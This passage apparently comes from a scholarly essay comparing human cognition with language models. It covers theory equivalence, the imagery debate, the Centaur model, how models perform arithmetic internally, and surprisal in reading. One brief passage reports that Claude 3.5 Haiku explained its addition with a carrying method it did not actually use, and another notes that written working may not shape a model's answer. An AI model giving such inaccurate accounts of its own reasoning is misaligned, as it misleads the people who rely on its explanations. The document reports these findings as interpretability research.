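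One of his examples is deciding whether a tilted letter R is normal or a mirror image. In one theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it in small steps until it is upright. In a rival theory, the mind holds statements about the letter's lines and angles, and each step changes the stated angle by the same small amount. The two theories predict the same answers and the same number of steps for each tilt.

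The general recipe uses a translation, f, which turns each state of the first representation into a state of the second, and its reverse, f⁻¹. If the first theory has a process T, the second can use

T* = f T f⁻¹,

which works from right to left. It translates the state back into the first representation, applies T and translates the result forward again. The outcome corresponds exactly to the outcome of T. Three operations might take longer than one, but Anderson supposes that they run fast enough to keep pace with T, and says that too little was known about the brain to rule this out. In practice, he adds, a theorist can usually find something simpler than the recipe, as with the stated angle.

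Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the fallacies Hayes-Roth alleges is the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. Anderson does make this a condition. If memory stores the exact shape of each letter in one theory and only its name in the other, the name cannot be translated back into the shape, and the recipe fails. Anderson thinks the theories he cares about meet the condition, since statements can express everything in a picture.

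Anderson builds the mimic to go through matching states in the same order, so it meets Buller's definition of strong equivalence, at least if T* counts as a single step. He sympathises with people who feel that the distinction between such theories is then almost meaningless. His argument therefore threatens claims about the form of a representation more than claims about the sequence of steps. The capacity-sharing search is a greater problem for claims about sequence, because its comparisons overlap, unlike those of a serial search.

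### How far Pylyshyn's reply goes

Pylyshyn's view that reaction times are evidence about how people reach their answers does not by itself answer Anderson's argument, because Anderson's mimic also reproduces those times. *Constraining Functional Architecture* names Anderson among those who might disagree with Pylyshyn's approach. In that paper, Pylyshyn adds that science aims to connect regularities in behaviour with the mechanisms that cause them, not just to describe the regularities. He calls a model principled if it meets his demand for independent evidence, and ad hoc otherwise.

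This is a strong reply to a mimic that relies on very fast translations. The theorist chose the speed of f and f⁻¹ to match the data, and experiments can test that choice in other tasks.

The reply is weaker when the mimicking model is as simple as the original. Changing a stated angle in small steps is no more contrived than rotating a grid in small steps. A serial search and a capacity-sharing search each have one quantity to fit to the slope of Sternberg's line, so Pylyshyn's preference for principled models gives no reason to choose between them.

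New kinds of evidence may do so, and Pylyshyn is rightly optimistic about finding them. He notes that 25 years earlier, psychologists either lacked many of the techniques for testing strong equivalence, including timing mental processes, or did not understand how to use them that way. He also cites studies of children's subtraction mistakes. Researchers needed many detailed rules to explain mistakes that otherwise looked random, and so found steps in an apparently simple skill without measuring reaction times.

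Anderson lists serial versus parallel processing among the issues that psychologists cannot decide. The parallel-serial tester shows that this was too pessimistic, since two models that make the same predictions in one experiment can make different ones in the next. A defender of the parallel model could revise it after each failure, but Pylyshyn objects to this kind of adjustment. Anderson also accepts that experiments can refute a model and all its equivalents. Behavioural evidence can therefore rule out whole families of algorithms, though it may never single out one representation.

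### Lists and language models

Little recent work on language models can be compared directly with Sternberg's. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes list length as a diagnostic for accuracy, not response time. People recall a smaller share of a longer list, but well-controlled experiments do not show the same decline when people only have to recognise whether an item was on the list. A language model whose recognition got worse with longer lists would therefore differ from people.

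A model that must answer yes or no in its next token uses the same number of layers however long the list is. In the standard design, each layer relates the current token to all the earlier ones at once, so the model could in principle compare the probe with every digit in parallel. Its complexity profile is flat if we count layers, but rises by the same amount for each extra digit if we count individual comparisons. If the computer's capacity were limited enough, the time in seconds would also rise, as it does in the capacity-sharing model, even though the program never compared the digits one by one.

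## Mental imagery and the Centaur model: timings a system may produce because it knows them

Sternberg's students took longer over longer lists, and both the serial and the parallel explanations rest on the assumption that the extra time was spent on extra work. But people can also take a certain amount of time because they know how long something should take. An actor might silently count to ten seconds before a line, and we learn nothing from the pause about how memory or speech works. Psychologists argued for decades over whether something like this explains the best-known reaction times in the study of mental imagery. A related question now arises about Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments.

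### Rotating and scanning images

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two drawings showed the same object in orientations up to 180 degrees apart. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so that people could not find the answer by spotting a distinctive feature. The adults pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

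For "same" pairs, reaction times rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0 degrees to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The average rate was roughly 60 degrees per second. Turning the object in depth took no longer than turning the drawing in its own plane, although a turn in depth changes the drawing much more. All eight people said they had imagined rotating one object to match the other and could not do it faster than a certain speed.

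Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, had eleven students memorise a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks. The students then pictured the map, focused on one landmark and heard the name of a second object. If that object was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The seven landmarks form 21 pairs, all different distances apart, and the correlation between distance and average response time was 0.97.

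The students might have been stepping through a remembered list of landmarks, with more entries between the distant ones. Kosslyn and his colleagues tested this using three letters on a line, with zero, one or two letters between the starting point and the target. Times increased with the number of letters in between, but they also increased with distance when that number stayed the same. Another group learned the island map but only had to say, as fast as possible, whether the second landmark was on it. For this group, the correlation between time and distance was 0.09.

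Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that mental images are "quasi-pictorial". An image has no literal size, but in their view it preserves distances as the perception of a picture does. They also held that scanning an image takes time for the same reason that scanning a picture does.

### Tacit knowledge

Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, defends a different explanation, which he had been developing since the 1970s. He argues that people asked to imagine an event simulate what they believe they would see if it happened, including how long it would take. They know that a speck takes longer to cross an island than a beach, so they wait longer before pressing the button. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use without necessarily being able to state it.

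Pylyshyn's example is the *Minute Waltz*, which he takes to last about a minute. If we asked someone to imagine a whole performance in vivid detail and they claimed to have finished in ten seconds, we would say they had not done it. In the same way, a student whose imagined speck crossed the whole island as quickly as it crossed a beach would seem to have misunderstood the instructions. Pylyshyn therefore thinks the scanning results had to come out roughly as they did, whatever form images take in the mind.

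He makes the same point with colours. To work out what colour they would see through overlapping yellow and blue filters, many people picture the filters and look at the overlap. Those who don't know how filters combine generally get the colour wrong. The colour in the image depends on what the person knows about filters, so we can't use it to infer a mental mechanism for mixing colours.

Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan found in 1985 that people often fail to predict the results of scanning experiments, which seems to show that they lack the knowledge Pylyshyn's account requires. Pylyshyn answers that such predictions test people's theories of psychology, while his account requires them to know only what it would be like to watch the real event. The distinction is fair, but it makes his account harder to check, because researchers can no longer establish whether people have this knowledge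 by asking them.

### Cognitive penetrability

Pylyshyn's own check is cognitive penetrability, the second of his two tests of whether an operation is basic. The functional architecture may change with illness, drugs, growing up or long practice, but Pylyshyn argues in *Constraining Functional Architecture* that it cannot change just because a person learns a new fact or adopts a new goal. The architecture is supposed to help explain how beliefs and goals affect behaviour, and it could not do so if it changed with them.

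To test whether a pattern of responses is cognitively penetrable, researchers change what people believe or are trying to do and see whether the pattern changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief or goal. Suppose people move an imagined object more slowly when they believe it is heavy. The slower movement follows from what they know about weight, so a fixed mechanism for moving images cannot be the whole explanation.

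Not every effect of a belief shows that the affected process is cognitive. A person's heart beats faster when they expect an attack, but Pylyshyn denies that this makes the heart's activity a cognitive process, because the belief triggers a bodily reaction rather than an inference.

A pattern that passes this test may still depend on knowledge, because people do not abandon every belief as soon as someone tells them it is false. Failing the test is also inconclusive, because new instructions may change the operation under study, or they may lead people to use a different operation and leave the first one unchanged. Much of the dispute about imagery is about this second possibility.

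Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with a light at each landmark. Switching on one light switched off another. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the newly lit landmark, and their response times were unrelated to the distance between the landmarks. In another experiment, people focused on one landmark in their image and then gave its compass direction from a second landmark. Distance again had no effect, although people had to shift their attention to the second landmark to answer.

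A supporter of quasi-pictorial images can argue that people in the first experiment replaced an image of one lit landmark with an image of another, without scanning anything. This is harder to argue for the compass task, though people may have known some of the directions without consulting an image. The supporter can also point to another of Kosslyn's groups, who imagined zooming in on the first landmark until the rest of the island was out of view. Their instructions didn't mention a speck or scanning, and said only that they had to "see" the second landmark before responding. Their response times still had a correlation of 0.89 with distance, so the effect does not depend on telling people to imagine a journey.

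The experiments show that people can move their attention between imagined places with or without a delay that grows with distance. So the slope of Kosslyn's line cannot be the speed of a mechanism that people must use whenever they consult a mental image.

### Is rotation one operation?

In *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, Pylyshyn (1979) had people imagine rotating a figure and judge whether a smaller figure was part of it. Some of the parts were "good", meaning that their lines belonged together visually, and others were awkward fragments. If people rotate the whole image first and compare afterwards, an awkward part should add the same delay at every angle, which would raise the plot of response time against angle without making it steeper.

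The line did get steeper when people looked for awkward parts. Four practised people rotated figures at an apparent rate of 121 degrees per second when looking for good parts and 54 when looking for awkward ones, so a turn of 105 degrees would take about 0.9 seconds in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Pylyshyn concluded that people turn and compare the image piece by piece rather than rotating all of it rigidly. He allowed that some smaller operation in this process might still resemble rotation.

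This is good evidence against a single basic operation of rotating an image, but it gives little support to the tacit knowledge account. Nobody expects a real object to turn more slowly because someone is about to look for an awkward part of it, so people who were acting out how they believed objects rotate would have had no reason to slow down. The extra time seems to come from extra work. Pylyshyn nevertheless grouped scanning and rotation together in 1981, arguing that changes in instructions and tasks show both to be cognitively penetrable.

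### Replies to Pylyshyn

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) answered that tacit knowledge explains imagery only partly, if at all, and that it is unclear what theory Pylyshyn would replace theirs with. They also considered evidence about the brain crucial to settling the debate. Pylyshyn replied in 2003 that, unlike a picture, the pattern of activity in the cortex does not map properties such as an imagined object's size onto space.

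Some timings seem to depend on more than what people know. In 1982, Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker asked people to judge whether an arrow pointed at a dot they remembered. Judgments took longer for more distant dots, as people predicted, but they also took extra time at the shortest distance, which nobody predicted. Pylyshyn suggests that crowded items interfere with attention at short range. He may well be right, but his explanation attributes part of the pattern to a mechanism rather than to knowledge.

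Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared how people scan mental images with how they scan visible displays. The scanning rates were highly correlated, which Borst and Kosslyn took as evidence that the mind represents images and perceived objects similarly. Pylyshyn's account can accommodate the correlation if people know how fast they look across a scene. But if we can assume people have whatever knowledge the data require, the account risks fitting too many possible results. A better test would be to give people a false belief about how long an event takes, then see whether the event they imagine follows that belief or the way they actually see.

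### Imitating another machine

Pylyshyn saw that the problem might extend beyond imagery. A person can work through any computer program by hand, given enough paper and time. Someone could therefore imitate a machine with a quite different architecture and spend the same time on each of its operations. A psychologist who timed this person would learn about the imitated machine but not about the basic operations of the mind.

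He answers by assuming that very short times reflect only basic operations. For example, people could hardly pace their comparisons deliberately at Sternberg's 38 milliseconds per digit. Mental rotation and image scanning take a second or more, which leaves plenty of time for deliberate pacing.

This defence relies on a human limitation. A program can print any reaction time, however short and regular, so the defence does not apply to programs.

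### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, which means training it further on a narrower body of text. This text, called Psych-101, consists of written records of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. The researchers scored the model only on its predictions of people's responses, so training did not reward it for predicting the wording of the instructions.

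The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured fit by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the response a person made, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised cognitive models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one. It also did better when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, for instance by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

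The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could use a person's earlier choices in the experiment to pick up on individual habits. Still, Centaur clearly predicts human choices well. Musslick and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can predict each response from the previous ones but still behave implausibly when it has to produce the whole sequence itself. Binz's team tested for this in three experiments. In one, a gambling task with two slot machines, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points when it made all the choices itself, and people earned 52.8.

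They also examined reaction times, using Hick's law, according to which people take longer to respond when the response is more uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible response. Two equally likely responses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.47. The researchers calculated entropies from Centaur's probabilities and used a regression to predict nearly four million human reaction times from them. The regression accounted for 87% of the variance, against 75% with Llama's entropies and 77% with those of the specialised models. These figures include variance that the regression assigned to differences between groups in the data, such as some people being slower than others, so the gap between the models is more informative than the 87% itself.

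Centaur does no extra work on uncertain choices. The predicted times come from a formula that the researchers fitted to human data, so even accurate predictions do not measure how much work the model does or explain why people are slow.

Entropy also depends only on the probabilities of the responses, so two models that assign the same probabilities have the same entropies, even if one computes them by search and the other looks them up. Centaur's success in predicting reaction times therefore adds nothing to what its success in predicting choices had already shown about its algorithm. Binz and colleagues correctly claim only that Centaur can "predict measures beyond pure choice data".

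### The critics

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur with his colleagues and called it "absurd". O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (*Science*), reported that the model recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people recall about seven, and that its reaction times were also superhuman.

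The reaction times are less informative than the digit result, because neither the milliseconds a model writes down nor the speed of its computer shows how effort varies from one problem to another. A limit of about seven items, by contrast, is part of what psychologists mean by the human functional architecture. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists a digit-span experiment among the tasks in Psych-101. Centaur learned to predict people's answers in that experiment without acquiring their limit, because after fine-tuning it could still draw on every digit in the preceding text.

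Asking Centaur to recall 256 digits is a fair test, even if the task is far outside anything in the training data, because Binz's team presented Centaur as a model of behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues add that nobody has severely tested the model by checking for the particular effects that distinguish one psychological theory from another. They also argue that even a model with human limits would not necessarily explain those limits. They do consider the Psych-101 dataset valuable.

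A later test, part of the dispute described in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, altered the instructions for four tasks. With the instructions missing or misleading, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models did. People given different instructions would have chosen differently, since psychologists usually use instructions to change what participants believe and want, but Centaur's predictions were much less sensitive to them. Some of its success probably comes from patterns in the sequence of answers. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) raises a similar suspicion.

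Even when a model makes the same mistakes as people, it may use a different method. In the two-step task, a person picks a spaceship, lands on a planet and looks for treasure. Some people tend to repeat whatever choice last led to treasure, others plan ahead using their knowledge of where each ship usually goes, and many combine the two. Centaur reproduces this mixture. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts the match but notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. Centaur's parameters might contain an equivalent, but researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

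*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, arguing that the same approach would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not a mind produced them. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes every Centaur experiment as the same loop, in which the model receives the experiment's text and its own outputs so far and produces the next output. Remembering digits and choosing spaceships involve the same procedure under this description, so it cannot explain why people find one harder than the other.

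Centaur may still help researchers find explanations. According to O'Grady's article, Binz suggests using it to try out experiments before running them on people. His team also used it to improve a theory of how people choose between two products using four expert ratings. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had produced the original theory, that people pick the product with more positive ratings and let the best expert break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. A formula that combines the number of positive ratings with the quality of the experts then fitted the data as well as Centaur and, unlike Centaur, is simple enough to understand. However, the formula describes only what people choose. Researchers would need other evidence,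 such as response times, to learn in what order, if any, people consult the ratings.

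## Mental arithmetic in people and in language models

To find out whether Centaur plans its choices, researchers would have to examine its internal computations. Several groups have done this with other language models to learn how the models add. Psychologists have studied how people add for much longer, but they have had to infer it from response times and mistakes.

### Counting or remembering

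In 1972, the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman timed first-graders on sums no larger than 5 + 4. The smaller of the two numbers best predicted how long a child took, as Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) recount in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*. Each unit of the smaller number added about 410 milliseconds. Groen and Parkman inferred that the children started from the larger number and counted up by ones.

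For 3 + 6, a child using this method starts at 6 and counts 7, 8, 9, which is three steps. For 8 + 7, the child starts at 8 and needs seven steps to reach 15. At 410 milliseconds a step, 8 + 7 should take about 1.6 seconds longer than 3 + 6.

For adults, each unit added only 20 milliseconds, which Groen and Parkman thought was too fast for counting. They proposed that adults remember the answers and count only when memory fails, on about 5% of trials. If adults then count at the children's speed of 410 milliseconds per unit, each unit adds an average of 0.05 × 410 ≈ 20 milliseconds.

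Under this account, an adult usually retrieves the answers to 3 + 6 and 8 + 7 from memory on the first try, and 8 + 7 takes only about 80 milliseconds longer on average. Counting at 20 milliseconds a step would produce the same average difference, but the individual times would differ. An adult who counted would take about 80 milliseconds longer on 8 + 7 every time. An adult who retrieved the answers would take equally long on both sums nineteen times in twenty. The twentieth time, retrieval would fail, and the answer would be late by 1.2 seconds for 3 + 6 and 2.9 seconds for 8 + 7.

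Later psychologists mostly abandoned the idea that adults add by counting. Mark Ashcraft and his colleagues found that response times rose with the square of the sum, while counting should produce a straight line. This was weak evidence, because the sum and its square correlated at 0.966 across their problems. Others tried to explain why people might retrieve 15 from memory more slowly than 9. Large sums appear less often in school textbooks, and children who count make more mistakes on them, so wrong answers may stay in memory and compete with the right one. In that case, 8 + 7 is slow because of how people learned it, and the size of the numbers matters only by coincidence.

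This possibility complicates Pylyshyn's test, which treats an operation as non-basic if its resource use grows with the input. Retrieval slowed by poor practice would produce a rising profile without any hidden loop, as the disk drive did.

Adults also don't always retrieve the answer from memory. In a 1996 study by Jo-Anne LeFevre and her colleagues, participants said they had retrieved the answer for more than 80% of small sums but only 47% of sums above 10, excluding "ties" such as 8 + 8. Someone who doesn't retrieve the answer to 8 + 7 might turn it into 8 + 2 + 5.

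Barrouillet and Thevenot doubt that adults retrieve even small sums from memory. They analysed the response times of 91 adults who solved every sum of two numbers from 1 to 4, six times each. Apart from ties such as 2 + 2, which people answered unusually fast, times rose by about 20 milliseconds whenever either number increased by one. These times correlated more strongly with the sum (0.89) than with the smaller number (0.67). Even 4 + 1 took longer than 3 + 1, and it is hard to believe that adults remember it less well. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggest that most adults move quickly along a mental number line or counting sequence.

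Fifteen of the 91 adults showed no effect of size for either number. They were also the fastest, so they probably did retrieve the answers. If adults differ in this way, a model can at most share a method with some of them, so no model can be strongly equivalent to adults in general.

### What wrong answers reveal

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, set out to explain why a child makes a mistake, not just to identify it. They treated many mistakes as the result of following a faulty procedure, or "bug", correctly. One common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Take the subtraction

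742 − 58.

Given 742 − 58, the child takes 2 from 8 in the units column and writes 6, then takes 4 from 5 in the tens column and writes 1. There is nothing below the 7, so the child copies it and gets 716. The correct answer is 684. The same child would get 759 − 36 right, because no column requires borrowing.

Another child borrows when necessary but forgets to take one from the next column. For 742 − 58, this child calculates 12 − 8 = 4 and 14 − 5 = 9, copies the 7 and gets 794. Both children fail whenever a problem requires borrowing, so they could get the same mark on a test, but their wrong answers show that they follow different steps. The problems need to be chosen carefully, though, because both children answer 35 for 42 − 17.

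Brown and Burton's program BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY analysed the work of thousands of students. Brown and VanLehn report that this produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs, but they call the catalogue an ad hoc theory. It can describe a child's errors as a combination of listed bugs, but it does not explain why children have those bugs and not others. In 1980 they proposed a theory to predict the bugs, in which a child who reaches a step they cannot carry out, such as 2 − 8, improvises a "repair" and continues. This theory is closer to what Pylyshyn called a principled model, because its predictions about which bugs exist can be wrong.

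Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that diagnostic programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Errors reveal a child's procedure only if the child uses it consistently, and perhaps many children do not.

### How researchers trace a calculation

Researchers can read every intermediate number in a language model, but working out what the numbers mean is difficult. Each layer contains thousands of simple units called neurons, and each neuron's output, or activity, is a single number.

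One tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to read a fact from the model's activity, such as whether a sum involves a carry. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activity. They might run the model on 36 + 59, save the activity of one layer, and insert it while the model works on 21 + 17. If the answer shifts from 38 towards 95, that layer's activity affects the answer. They can also set chosen neurons to zero and see which sums the model then gets wrong.

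In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later ones. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

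A claim of strong equivalence needs this kind of evidence, which concerns the intermediate states and their order. But Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### A rough sum and a last digit

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two pathways at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum at about 92, while the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

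The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It also activates in text that contains no written sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus the volume number. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

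The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced the calculation in that conversation, they found the same two pathways as before, not the procedure the model had described. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition through a separate process. People's accounts of their own thinking can go wrong in a similar way, as Nisbett and Wilson argued.

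A person who remembers that 6 + 9 = 15 has something in common with this model, but a person who carries the 1 uses a state that the traced calculation lacks. In the school method, a person carries the 1 from the units to the tens before working out the tens digit. The model instead gets the tens digit from a rough estimate, which it makes without first adding the units.

The two methods could still produce some of the same mistakes. If the pathways combine as described, an estimate of 89 instead of 92 would lead to 85, the nearest number that ends in 5. A person who forgets to carry also gets 85. An estimate of 101 would lead to 105, which a forgotten carry cannot explain. Researchers who had only the answers would need many errors to tell the methods apart, and Lindsey and colleagues traced only a few sums.

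### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. The models' internal activity appeared to represent each number as a position on each of several circles and a position along a line.

Adding on a circle works like adding hours on a clock. Suppose a circle has ten positions, 36 degrees apart. The number 6 is then at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, or position 5. The circle gives the last digit but loses the carry, because a full turn ends where it began. On a circle with 100 positions, 3.6 degrees apart, 36 and 59 give

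129.6 + 212.4 = 342 degrees,

which is position 95. But its neighbours, 94 and 96, are so close that slight noise could confuse them. The smaller circles help to separate them. On a circle with just two positions, for odd and even, 95 is directly opposite both.

Researchers first found this method, known as the Clock algorithm, in a small network built only for sums that wrap around. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes how the network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and eventually got all the others right, so it could not have relied on memorised answers.

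To test whether the larger models use the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activity for a number with values calculated from the circles and the line. This steered the model towards the right answer almost as well as the real activity did. They did not find out how the model combines two numbers' positions into the position of the sum. They suspect that it uses identities such as

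cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

but could not isolate this calculation. So they have good evidence about the representation and less about the operation on it, and strong equivalence requires both.

A model that adds in this way computes the final angle directly from the formula, without counting, whereas a person who counts from 6 to 9 passes through 7 and 8. The formula also requires no more computation for 8 + 7 than for 3 + 6. Mental rotation, by contrast, took Shepard and Metzler's volunteers longer for larger angles.

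### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion after examining GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the problem. For 226 − 68, one active neuron boosts every answer between 150 and 180. If another boosted answers ending in 8, both would boost 158, 168 and 178, and a few more such neurons could single out the correct answer, 158.

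Researchers could reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic performance using about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the layers that matter most, and they could classify 91% of the most important neurons by the pattern they respond to. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points, while accuracy on other problems fell much less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

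The two studies tested some of the same models, so their findings should be compatible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) largely reconciles them. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group calculates the sum's position on one circle. A neuron that fires when the answer is odd therefore looks like a crude heuristic on its own, but it is also part of a circle with two positions, odd and even. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for odd and even, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring numbers.

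The model uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the activity from such a question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to print 14 or 114. A person who recites September, October and so on takes six steps, and so reaches the same answer by a different method. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they caution that other models may add differently.

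Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, take such findings as evidence that language models generally rely on many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. They cite a study of GPT-2, an older model, in which researchers repeatedly searched for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone. They found several sets with little overlap, so no single circuit could be identified as the model's method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) likewise allows that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in a model.

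Strong equivalence is harder to establish when a model combines several mechanisms, but it is still meaningful, because the mechanisms and the rule for combining them make up an algorithm that researchers can compare with another. People also use more than one method, sometimes retrieving an answer and sometimes counting. However, they probably use only one on a given trial, while the model's mechanisms all contribute to the same answer.

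### Carrying without a column

Small sums can hide the problem of carrying, because all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models read and write numbers up to at least 361 as single tokens. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, sums of three ten-digit numbers. Unlike the school method, which starts on the right, the model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that the carry comes from.

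Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. Suppose that the two columns to the right of a digit add up to 9 and 9. Their contribution is

9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99,

so the correct carry is 0, but a slight overestimate turns it into 1. If the columns add up to 3 and 2, their contribution is 0.32 and the same overestimate does no harm. The model's errors were concentrated near these thresholds, and the wrong digit was usually off by one.

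A person who carries correctly has no such thresholds. Neither pair of columns produces a carry, so that person should be no more likely to make a carrying mistake on the first than on the second. This difference could show up in the answers, so we could test for it without access to the model's neurons.

### When the model shows its working

All these results concern answers that a model gives without writing out its working. A model that writes out its working can add one column at a time, and its text often follows the school method, but the written steps may not affect the answer.

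Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied written arithmetic in versions of Olmo-3, an open model, from three stages of training. The final version was 6.2 percentage points more accurate with written working than without it, on problems it finished both ways. Dalton then blocked the model's access to parts of its working as it continued. Blocking the line that used a carry did no more damage than blocking a random line, probably because the line before it also stated the carry. Blocking both lines changed the corresponding digit of the answer more often than blocking a random pair.

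The written carry therefore seems to matter, although blocking it also disrupted other digits. Dalton could also read a carry from the model's internal activity using probes, but could not reliably control it. In one test, Dalton replaced activity in 64 sums with activity from sums with the opposite carry, and none of the answers changed in the way the school method predicts. A more flexible technique succeeded in 12.5% of cases for the final version. These failures do not rule out an internal carry, since Dalton may have looked in the wrong place. To Dalton's knowledge, nobody has yet established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm internally.

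A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then "3 + 5 + 1 = 9" writes the same steps as a child adding on paper. If those steps determine its answer, the two may share an algorithm in which adding two digits counts as a single operation. They can still differ in how they carry out that operation. The child may remember that 6 + 9 = 15 or count up to it, while the model may find it by rotation. In Pylyshyn's terms, both would be running the school method on an architecture that they emulate, and matching written steps would not show that they share the basic operations underneath.

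## Reading times and the predictability of words

Readers cannot write down their steps as a child adding on paper can, because they usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word and cannot say how they understood it. But they tend to slow down at words that are hard to predict. Language models learn to predict words, so researchers can take a difficulty score from a model for each word and compare it with the time people spend there.

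### Surprisal

Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

effort ∝ −log₂ p(word | preceding words).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose a reader who has read "The dog chased the" gives "cat" a probability of 1/4 and "postman" 1/64. "Cat" then carries 2 bits, because 4 = 2², and "postman" carries 6, because 64 = 2⁶. According to the theory, the effort that depends on predictability should be three times as great for "postman" as for "cat". The length and other properties of "postman" may add more effort.

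Hale and Levy justified the formula in different ways (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*). Hale started from a grammar that assigns a probability to every sentence structure. Each new word rules out some structures. If the structures that fit the words so far have a total probability of 0.08, and those that also fit the next word have a total of 0.02, that word's surprisal is −log₂(0.02/0.08) = 2 bits. Levy showed that surprisal also equals the amount by which a word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence, whatever grammar those beliefs involve. In Levy's version, beliefs about structure affect effort only through the probability of the next word.

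Yoshida and colleagues place surprisal theory at Marr's computational level. It specifies how hard each word should be to process, but not how readers arrive at their predictions.

### Timing readers

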